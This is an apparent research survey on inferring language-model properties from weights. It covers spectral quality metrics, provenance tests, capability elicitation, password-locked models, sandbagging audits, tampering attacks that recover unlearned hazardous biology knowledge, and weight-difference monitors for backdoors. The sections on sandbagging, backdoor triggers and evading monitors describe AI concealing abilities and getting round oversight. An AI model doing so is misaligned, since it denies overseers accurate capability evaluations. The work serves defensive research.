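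Martin and colleagues conclude that weighted α is better for comparing well-trained models in one series, and that plain α is better for spotting badly trained ones. They also advise caution in comparing very different architectures. This advice is reasonable for someone who knows roughly what model they have, but a person with an unfamiliar file may not know which comparison they are making.

### Good models with bad scores, and the reverse

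Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that none of these scores is reliably related to quality. They first object to scores that depend on the size of the eigenvalues, such as weighted alpha, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make these scores as large or as small as we like without changing any output.

Plain α passes this test, because rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the ratios between its eigenvalues. It would fail if each unit were rescaled by its own factor, which ReLU networks also allow. For example, if the weight matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1 and 1, but multiplying the first row of W by 10 changes them to 100 and 1.

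The researchers also tested α by replacing trained layers. They trained 100 networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the supposedly good range of 2 to 6. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting values reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often moved that layer's α far outside the range. Filling a layer with new random numbers reduced accuracy to about chance, but in some of these networks the layer's α was still around 5.

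The researchers repeated the second experiment on larger models, randomising one layer at a time and comparing that layer's new α with the model's performance. The rank correlations were all close to zero, the value that indicates no relationship. They were 0.006 for the image network ResNet34, −0.036 for an image transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large.

So α is not a dependable sign of quality in an arbitrary weights file. The replacement experiments are weaker evidence about models trained in the usual way, because ordinary training doesn't produce a good network with one random layer. A high α correctly indicates that such a layer is untrained, but it doesn't show that the whole network is bad.

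In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Mason-Williams and colleagues held each layer's eigenvalues fixed throughout training, so that α stayed between 2 and 6 in one group of networks, between 10 and 12 in a second, and between 18 and 20 in a third. All three groups reached similar accuracy, somewhat below that of the normally trained networks. They accept that most well-trained models have an α between 2 and 6, but attribute this to the usual starting weights and training algorithms.

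By contrast, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) describes tail statistics as surprisingly strong predictors and looks for a statistical explanation of their success. Both views could be partly right if the correlation depends on which models one compares. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) supports this idea with controlled experiments in which the predictive power of α depended mainly on whether the networks differed in data quality or in training settings.

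### Predicting the benchmark scores of language models

Zhang and colleagues used α to predict the benchmark scores of 499 language models from a public leaderboard, with between 19 million and 70 billion weights. They kept a separate α for each of seven matrices in every layer, which gives 224 values for a model with 32 layers, rather than averaging over the layers. To predict a model's score, they found the three models with the most similar α values and averaged their known scores, counting the closer models more heavily.

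On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models' scores ranged from 23 to about 71, and the predictions were off by 1.95 points on average. The researchers compared their method with EmbedLLM, which runs each model on a fixed set of prompts and uses the resulting activations.

| Benchmark | Average error, eigenvalues only | Average error, EmbedLLM |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 |
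| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) | 2.99 | 1.96 |

For a model with 7 billion weights, the eigenvalue method took 337 seconds and EmbedLLM took 2,633.

These errors are small, but they may reflect how closely the models are related more than how good they are. Many models on such leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known models, and fine-tuning barely changes the eigenvalues. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B all had a similarity of 0.97 or more with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues split the 499 models at random, so a model's nearest neighbours probably include close relatives with nearly the same benchmark score. Unterthiner and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by training only one network for each combination of settings.

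### Two models with the same score

Suppose two language models behave identically except on one input in a billion, where only the second can do something extra, such as decode an obscure cipher. Their accuracy over all inputs can differ by at most 0.0000001 percentage points, while the MMLU predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. Predicting accuracy more precisely wouldn't help to tell the models apart, because their accuracy is practically the same.

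The extra skill must still change the weights, so it might show up in α, but the effect would probably be tiny. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix might have an α of 2.85, about the value that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama-3.1. They use the top half of the eigenvalues, so k is 2,048 and the logarithms add up to about 1,107. If the skill adds one strongly stretched direction, with an eigenvalue 100 times λ₀, the sum increases by roughly ln 100, or 4.6, and α falls from 2.85 to 2.84. Fine-tuning a model to write in a more formal style could change α just as much.

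A score computed from weights compares a model with others that have already been tested. It can show that the model's weights resemble those of models that got about 60% on MMLU, but not which questions the model would answer correctly. It also can't identify a skill that nobody tested in the other models, or rule out an ability that a better prompt would bring out. Detectors of planted behaviour usually need a more specific target, such as a change from the parent model.

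### Whether two models have a common ancestor

Weights reveal much more about where a model came from. Since fine-tuning barely changes the eigenvalues, Zhang and colleagues could also use them to identify a model's parent from its weights alone. They took 128 models derived from eight base models, all with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and matched each to the base model it most resembled. They were right for 126, and most of the confusion was between closely related bases, such as two versions of Mistral.

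The method works less well when there is no list of candidates, because no single similarity cut-off correctly separates related models from unrelated ones. Llama-2-7B has a similarity of 0.92 with the original Llama-7B, although the researchers class the two as unrelated, while a model made by merging several others has a similarity of only 0.80 with one of those models.

The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a probability instead. Two models count as independent if their training began from separate random weights. The test works because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If two models are independent, unit 17 in the first is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the second than to resemble any other unit there. A fine-tuned model's unit 17 usually does resemble its parent's unit 17, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units.

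The test has three steps:

1. Compare the weights of every unit in a layer of one model with those of every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the greatest total similarity.
3. Calculate how closely this pairing follows the original order, and how likely such a close match would be if the models were independent.

In a layer of ten units, the probability that independent models would match perfectly (unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on) is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, so the probability is far smaller. The calculation holds whatever data the models learned from, as long as training treated all units in a layer alike.

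Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests gave extremely small probabilities for all 69. The related pairs included some with Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. This version of the test can use the weights alone.

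Someone trying to hide a model's origin can defeat the first test by changing the file without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that pairs units by their activations, which requires running at least part of each model. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it still worked after the changes they tried, and it can compare models with different architectures. They used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues later compared the same two models using only eigenvalues. Their method left four layers of the larger model unmatched, which agreed with earlier results from activations.

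Other tests don't need the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their output tokens agree more often than those of unrelated models with similar abilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original model's training data. Developers may not want to disclose this order, and the tests require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

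Knowing a model's parent can also help in assessing its abilities, because any skill or flaw found in the parent is worth looking for in the child. Finding that two models are independent is less informative, because under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a model trained to imitate another's outputs counts as independent of it, even though it may have picked up much of the other's behaviour.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

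A language model's input table holds a row of weights for each token. The table is unusual because we know which token each row belongs to, so an odd row points to a particular input.

Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so its vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the training data. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username with its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When people asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model produced unrelated words.

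Such tokens leave traces in the weights. If a token doesn't occur in a training example, the slope of the loss with respect to its row in the input table is zero. The row of a token that never occurs therefore keeps its starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training rule shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In the output table, which the model uses to score each token, training lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next. This pushes the rows of tokens that never come next in much the same direction, so they end up similar.

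Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used signs of this kind to rank the tokens of many open-weight models from the weights alone. They then ran the models to check whether they could repeat the most suspicious tokens, and found under-trained tokens in a wide range of them.

This is a real example of finding hidden behaviour by reading weights. A token may occur in fewer than one input in a billion, yet a computer can scan the whole table in seconds. But the method doesn't show what the model will do when the token appears in its input, and it wouldn't find the cipher skill if the cipher used ordinary letters.

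### Working back to the training data

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to work out what text a developer had used for fine-tuning. They used the weights from before and after fine-tuning and a large collection of public text. They could estimate how training on any passage in the collection would change the weights by running the model on it and calculating the gradient of the loss, so the method requires more than reading the weights. They then looked for a set of passages whose combined effect best matched the actual weight difference.

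One of their tests involved sorting news articles by topic. A model trained on the passages they selected reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly selected passages and 88% for one trained on the real training data.

The selected passages may not be the ones the developer used. In the toy network, one training step on the input (7, 3) raised unit A's outgoing weight from 0.8 to 0.864. A step on (5, 1) or (104, 100) would have raised it by the same amount, because the change depends only on the difference between the two numbers, which is 4 in each case. Someone who saw the change could work out that difference but not the numbers themselves. Changes in the other weights would narrow down the possibilities, but a real weight difference is the total effect of many steps, and very different sets of documents could produce roughly the same total. A few unusual documents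 among thousands would contribute little to that total and would be easy to miss, even if they taught the model to decode the cipher.

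## Capabilities that are present but not shown

A model's ordinary replies may not show everything it can do. Suppose someone gives a model a paragraph in cipher and it replies that the letters are meaningless. It may be unable to decode the paragraph, or it may succeed once the user explains that each letter stands for another and asks it to decode one word at a time. Researchers can't tell which is true from scores computed from the weights, such as α. To find out, they prompt the model in other ways, train it further or change its activations while it runs.

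### What it means to have a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. What "tried" means for a language model is less clear. In practice, testers get a model to attempt a task by giving it help, such as a clearer prompt or a few training examples, so whether they find a capability depends on how much help they allow.

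| What a tester measures | Help the model gets | Who can give this help |
|---|---|---|
| Default performance | None beyond an ordinary request | Any user |
| Performance with good prompting | Better instructions, worked examples, tools | Any user who finds the right prompt |
| Performance after brief training | Up to a few hundred training examples | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service |
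| What the model could learn | Millions of examples and a lot of computing | Well-funded groups with the weights |

We can put this more exactly. Let H be the set of all the kinds of help we allow, and let score(h) be the model's score on the task with help h. The model's capability on the task is then

C(H) = the largest score(h) for any h in H.

Allowing more kinds of help can raise C(H) but can't lower it. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a model can decode ciphers because only one of them allows training as a kind of help.

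We also have to rule out help that supplies the skill itself. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French to English, where a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary. Under the paper's definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. This definition excludes training, so it suits a model that people can reach only through a website. For open weights, the broader definition that includes modest further training makes more sense.

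### Ten examples or ten million

If a test for capabilities allowed unlimited training, almost every large network would appear to have almost every capability. A network with random weights could learn to decode ciphers from enough examples, but nobody would say that its weights contain the skill. If a model needs only ten short examples, its weights probably already contain much of the necessary knowledge, because decoding a cipher requires knowing spelling, grammar and which words tend to occur together, and ten examples can't teach all that.

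These can be treated as two ends of a scale that measures how much has to be added to the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program may use the model, and it can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If each training example takes up 1,000 bytes, a program that trains on ten of them needs about 10 kilobytes plus the training code. A program that trains on ten million needs about 10 gigabytes, unless the examples compress well.

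The researchers estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, using checkpoints from different stages of training. After pre-training (the long first stage on general text), good scores were possible but often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. The estimates may be too high, because a shorter program that nobody has found could also work.

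The more that must be added to a model before it shows a capability, the less true it is to say that its weights contain that capability, and there is no natural point at which the claim becomes false. We should also compare the model with one that has no relevant training. If both need ten million examples to learn the task, the first model's weights contribute nothing. If the comparison model needs ten billion, the first model's weights contribute a lot, though it would still be misleading to say that it can already do the task.

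The number of examples is only a rough measure, since some examples are more informative than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Just before the model trains on an example, they record the probability p that it gives to the right answer. Encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer the model didn't expect costs more. Excess description length, or EDL, is

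Excess description length (EDL) takes the model's loss on each training example before training on it, subtracts the model's average loss on new examples after all training, and adds up the differences over all training examples.

Suppose a model answers questions with four options and at first gives the right option a probability of 25%, a loss of 2 bits. After one example the probability is 50%, a loss of 1 bit, and after two it stays at 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. The EDL is the total loss above that final level, which is 1.85 + 0.85, or 2.7 bits. Another model stays at 25% for 10,000 examples and then jumps to 90%, so its EDL is about 18,500 bits. The two models would get the same test results as each other before training and again after it, but the first needed only a hint about which of its skills to use.

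Donoway and colleagues illustrate such hints with the question "What is 2 + 2?". Acceptable answers might include "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show which kind the tester wants. They also point out that EDL depends on the training method. A large value may therefore mean the method was inefficient rather than that the model lacked the skill.

*Bits That Count* applied EDL to real language models of several families and sizes. Bringing out knowledge a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, and sometimes a single example was enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200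 bytes, which is too little to store much of a new skill.

### Models with a known hidden ability

In most real cases, nobody knows for certain whether the model had the skill before training. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by making models with a known hidden ability. They fine-tuned each model to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that score without the password.

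The main experiments used models of about 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in programs, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred answers, possibly because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. When the researchers instead trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the models scored higher than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their score with the password, however many answers were used.

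They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to mark the model's own answers right or wrong but no good answers to copy. In one version, the model writes many solutions, trains on the best ones and repeats the process. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining mistakes. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model imitated one with 1 billion weights, because the smaller model was so bad at mathematics that imitating it produced few correct solutions to reward.

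Deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason. To check whether late fine-tuning had made the lock superficial, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a made-up task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount. The experiment doesn't cover abilities beyond those of human experts, for which good answers to copy may not exist.

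Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built further models with password-protected abilities and compared ways of bringing them out. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's reply worked fairly well. Activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations during a forward pass, was not effective.

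### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities in a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, or a future model might do it to avoid restrictions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI and the company Anthropic.

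A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The rules required each sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points better on some test when the prompt contained a password. The other models could score no more than five points below the model they came from. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages, to make harmless models look suspicious.

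| Stage | Methods allowed | Person-hours | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reading transcripts, prompting, detectors that use activations | 160 | 1 of 5 |
| Second | Also training the models, on up to 16 correct answers per test | 80 | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Accusing every model without testing would have been right about two. Conversations with the models were especially misleading because the red team's sandbaggers convincingly resembled weaker models. Detectors that used activations were more informative. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

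Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they suspect it. This seems sensible, since a developer judging how dangerous a model is needs its best score more than an explanation for its earlier one. However, training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging did not restore the hidden performance, nor did training them to refuse less.

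The exercise was too small to give reliable detection rates, because it involved one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial round. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that instead reasons its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch because it could reveal its plans in writing, or harder to correct because it could resist the training.

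### Changing a model to estimate its worst behaviour

Prompting alone gives a lower bound on what a model might do in the worst case, because a tester can try only some of the possible prompts. The highest score the tester finds may be much lower than the highest score that any possible prompt would get. A single prompt that makes the model give dangerous instructions proves that the model can do so, but if the tester finds no such prompt, an untried one might still work.

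In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should also change the model itself. They compare this to how engineers design buildings for much heavier loads than anyone expects. Their tests change either the weights, for example by fine-tuning, or the activations during a forward pass.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. Here the target was biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Including checkpoints from different points in the process, they had 65 models. They applied five attacks that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with the model, then measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives about 25%. The results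 for four of the methods were:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would conclude that Representation Rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought most of it back. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning better, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

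Fine-tuning attacks also rarely underestimated what prompts could achieve. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers hadn't seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound on what prompts can do.

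Che and colleagues also used the tampering results to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would succeed. When each prediction drew on four attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predictions and results, from 0.77 to 0.83. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but there were too few models to establish whether the success of one reliably predicted the success of the other. All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the numbers may differ for other models. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks, defences and measurements for such tests, including checks on whether a model is still useful after tampering.

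Even fine-tuning an open-weight model gives only a lower bound on what users could make it do, because someone else may train it for longer or on better data. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only increase the work required.

None of these tests requires understanding the weights. Access to the weights helps testers measure capability mainly because they can train the model, change its activations, and return to the original copy to try something else. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do some of this too.

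### Whether training reveals a skill or creates it

A model may learn the skill during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attacks that recovered the most biology knowledge trained on biology papers, so the models could have relearned some of the answers. It seems unlikely that at most 128 passages covered most of the test, but the final score alone can't rule that out. This matters for the claim that the skill was already in the weights, though it may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release a model, because almost anyone could teach a model a skill that takes 128 passages.

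A model that shows a skill after fine-tuning on a few examples did not necessarily have it beforehand, because some skills are simple to teach. A linear rule with two inputs has two weights and a bias, so three well-chosen examples determine it. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from pre-training. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

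We also can't tell from the type of training whether it created a capability or brought out one the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that copying good answers can teach a model something it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

A higher score after training is also weak evidence of a new skill. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines acquisition as the highest score during fine-tuning minus the score before it. That definition would also count a skill that the model already had but didn't show. In one experiment with models that handle images and text, the score rose temporarily from about 13.9 to between 15.6 and 17.7, so a weak final score doesn't mean that the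 model never had the skill during training.

Testing skills that the training examples don't cover gives better evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's programming and mathematics abilities behind a password, then trained it on good answers in only one of the two subjects. This usually unlocked the other, though solutions to mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model to program. They also trained locked models on the weak model's answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though these examples were no better than the answers the models already gave without the password.

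Researchers also need to separate the skill from the form of the answer. A model may improve quickly because it has learned to write "The answer is 12" instead of a long discussion. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. Training on random answers provides another check. Random answers contain no pattern that would help with new questions, so EDL should be close to zero, and a clearly positive value would suggest a fault in the measurement.

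The most direct control is a similar model that lacks the relevant knowledge and receives the same training. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which prior knowledge caused the difference between quick and slow learning. A model whose developers filtered certain subjects out of its training data could also serve as a control. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. If a successfully filtered model needs 100,000 examples to reach a score that an unlearned model reaches with 100, the unlearned model probably kept most of the knowledge.

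## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B by July 2025. Many people have already tested the original model, so someone who downloads one of these versions may only need to find out what fine-tuning changed. All of that change is contained in the difference between the two models' weights.

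The toy network with the hidden fault shows why this helps. Suppose its parent had the same three units, except that all of unit C's weights were zero, and someone then set them to 1, 1, −1999 and 1000. The weight difference is zero for units A and B, so the reader can examine only the row for C, without working out what A and B do or what the network is for.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but only slightly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a small language model changed its matrices by only about 0.1% of their overall size. This helps explain why statistics of the whole file, such as α, barely change after fine-tuning. Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves only these small changes.

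The difference also has a direct meaning for each layer. If a layer multiplies its input activations a by the matrix W, then

W_new·a − W_old·a = ΔW·a,

where ΔW is the weight difference. So ΔW·a is how much fine-tuning changed the layer's output for that input. In the complete model, the input to a later layer usually changes too, because the earlier layers have changed.

### What the comparison requires

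The two models need the same architecture and the same order of units, which a parent and its fine-tuned version normally have. If the model card doesn't name the parent, researchers can check likely candidates with tests like those of Zhu and colleagues. The comparison isn't possible when a developer publishes only the fine-tuned model, or when a model was trained from scratch and so has no parent.

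The parent also has to be trustworthy. If unit C had already been in the parent, subtraction would have removed it along with everything else the two models share, and the difference would have looked harmless.

Suppose the parent is trustworthy but the fine-tuned version may contain a backdoor. An auditor could try to detect the backdoor, identify the word or phrase that triggers it, or find the computations that recognise the trigger and change the model's reply. Identifying the trigger is harder than detecting the backdoor, and success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others. Most work on weight differences has dealt only with detection.

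### The leading directions of a weight difference

The difference between two 4096 × 4096 matrices still has almost 17 million entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input activations, v, and adds another pattern, u, to the layer's output. The number σ is its strength, and the strongest piece comes first. Researchers call u and v directions because each is a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow.

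For example, suppose ΔW has rows (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3). Its first piece has σ₁ = 5, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (1, 0). The second has σ₂ = 0.5, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and u₂ = (0, 1). Fine-tuning has changed the layer's output by (5, 0) for the input (0.6, 0.8), but by only (0, 0.5) for the input (0.8, −0.6), which has the same length. The first piece therefore accounts for most of what fine-tuning did to this layer.

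Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the strongest pieces correspond to the main behaviours that a model learned during fine-tuning. They give a simple case in which this must be true. When a training step corrects a layer's output for the input a, it changes W by a matrix of the form g·aᵀ, where g depends on the error. If every step uses the same input, the changes add up to (g₁ + g₂ + …)·aᵀ, which is a single piece with a as its input direction. A trigger that recurs in many training examples might also leave a strong piece, because it produces similar activations each time. But real training mixes many inputs, so whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

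### Monitoring a model along these directions

*Watch the Weights* takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, one in the attention mechanism and one in the multi-layer perceptron. These matrices add their output directly to the activations that the layer passes on, so if a piece of the weight difference becomes active, its direction u should show up in those activations.

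The monitor then works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a large number of ordinary conversations.
2. For each token and each direction, compute the cosine similarity between the activations and the direction. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Record the lowest and highest similarity seen for each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

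The monitor's false-alarm rate has a simple upper bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and another one arrives. If all n come from the same source, the new one is as likely as any other to have the highest similarity for a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and, likewise, a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, which is about 4.4% for 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, probably because one unusual input tends to fall outside several ranges at once, and because the monitor ignores very small deviations.

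Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

| Type of fine-tuning | Models | Triggered replies flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters | 5 | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| All weights | 9, at five stages of training each | 93% to 100%, averaged by type of trigger | about 0.6% |
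| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The overall range in their text, 93% to 100%, leaves out the model at 67%. They think the monitor did worse on this model because the model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. That seems plausible, but when they trained a similar model with unusual trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70% of the replies.

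They also tried BEAT, a detector that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but on a smaller and less varied set of ordinary prompts.

The directions come from the weights alone, but using the monitor requires running the model. A company can use the monitor to block a trigger when someone uses it, but an auditor can't use it to find out in advance what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

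Subtracting the parent model's weights also mattered. When the researchers instead took the directions from the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Other changes that the directions reveal

The same monitor can detect questions about knowledge that developers tried to remove by unlearning. For three such models, it flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the relevant replies. The 36% was for a model whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from this model's activations while it ran, its score on the biology test rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. The score before unlearning was 63.7%, so this recovered about 77% of the loss without further training. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights, as it was in the models that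 Che and colleagues attacked by fine-tuning.

The researchers also looked for unknown changes in three popular chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model, GPT-5.1, then summarised what the conversations had in common. (Other researchers have trained language models to describe a weight difference directly in words.)

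The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The researchers therefore predicted that Qwen would use emoji more often than the other two models, and tested this on 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable. Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

OLMo's developers have published its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could also check the summaries against that data. About 5% to 8% of the examples were mathematical, but only 1.5% of the summaries mentioned mathematics. About 2% to 4% of the examples were political, and no summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much, and OLMo was indeed poor at mathematics. The summaries may also have missed some content, because many directions seemed to mix several functions. For example,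 two of the ten conversations for one direction in Llama were about Chinese politics, but the short summary mentioned only sentences cut off in the middle.

This kind of audit can find a backdoor only if someone happens to use the trigger in one of the conversations. The researchers also say someone who knows about the method could evade it.

### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned models

Another approach is to collect many models, some with backdoors and some without, and train a classifier to tell them apart. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each of a model's weights by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and flags the model if the total is high enough. Training the classifier means finding coefficients that separate the two groups of models.

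Because models have millions of weights, the researchers first selected the 1,000 that were individually most informative. They also subtracted the common parent's weights and rescaled the result. Subtraction alone doesn't affect whether such a classifier can separate the models, because it shifts them all by the same amount, but it helped when they combined it with rescaling.

Networks that started from separate random weights had no parent to subtract, and the arbitrary order of their units made their weights hard to compare. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights of each matrix from smallest to largest, which loses their positions but gives the same result whatever the order of the units. The classifier did far better on these networks with sorting than without it, when it sometimes did little or no better than guessing. Sorting slightly reduced performance on fine-tuned models,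 probably because the positions of their weights carried useful information.

Huster and colleagues report that such a classifier can separate clean from poisoned models in the large majority of the problems they tried. It's less clear what the classifier detects. In one set of image models, average weight size was no better than guessing, even though a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contained some information, but the researchers had no good explanation for this.

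LoRA adapters are a convenient target for this approach because each adapter is already a weight difference. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe an adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. They are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of the matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
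- σ₁ as a share of the sum of all the singular values;
- the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few pieces dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

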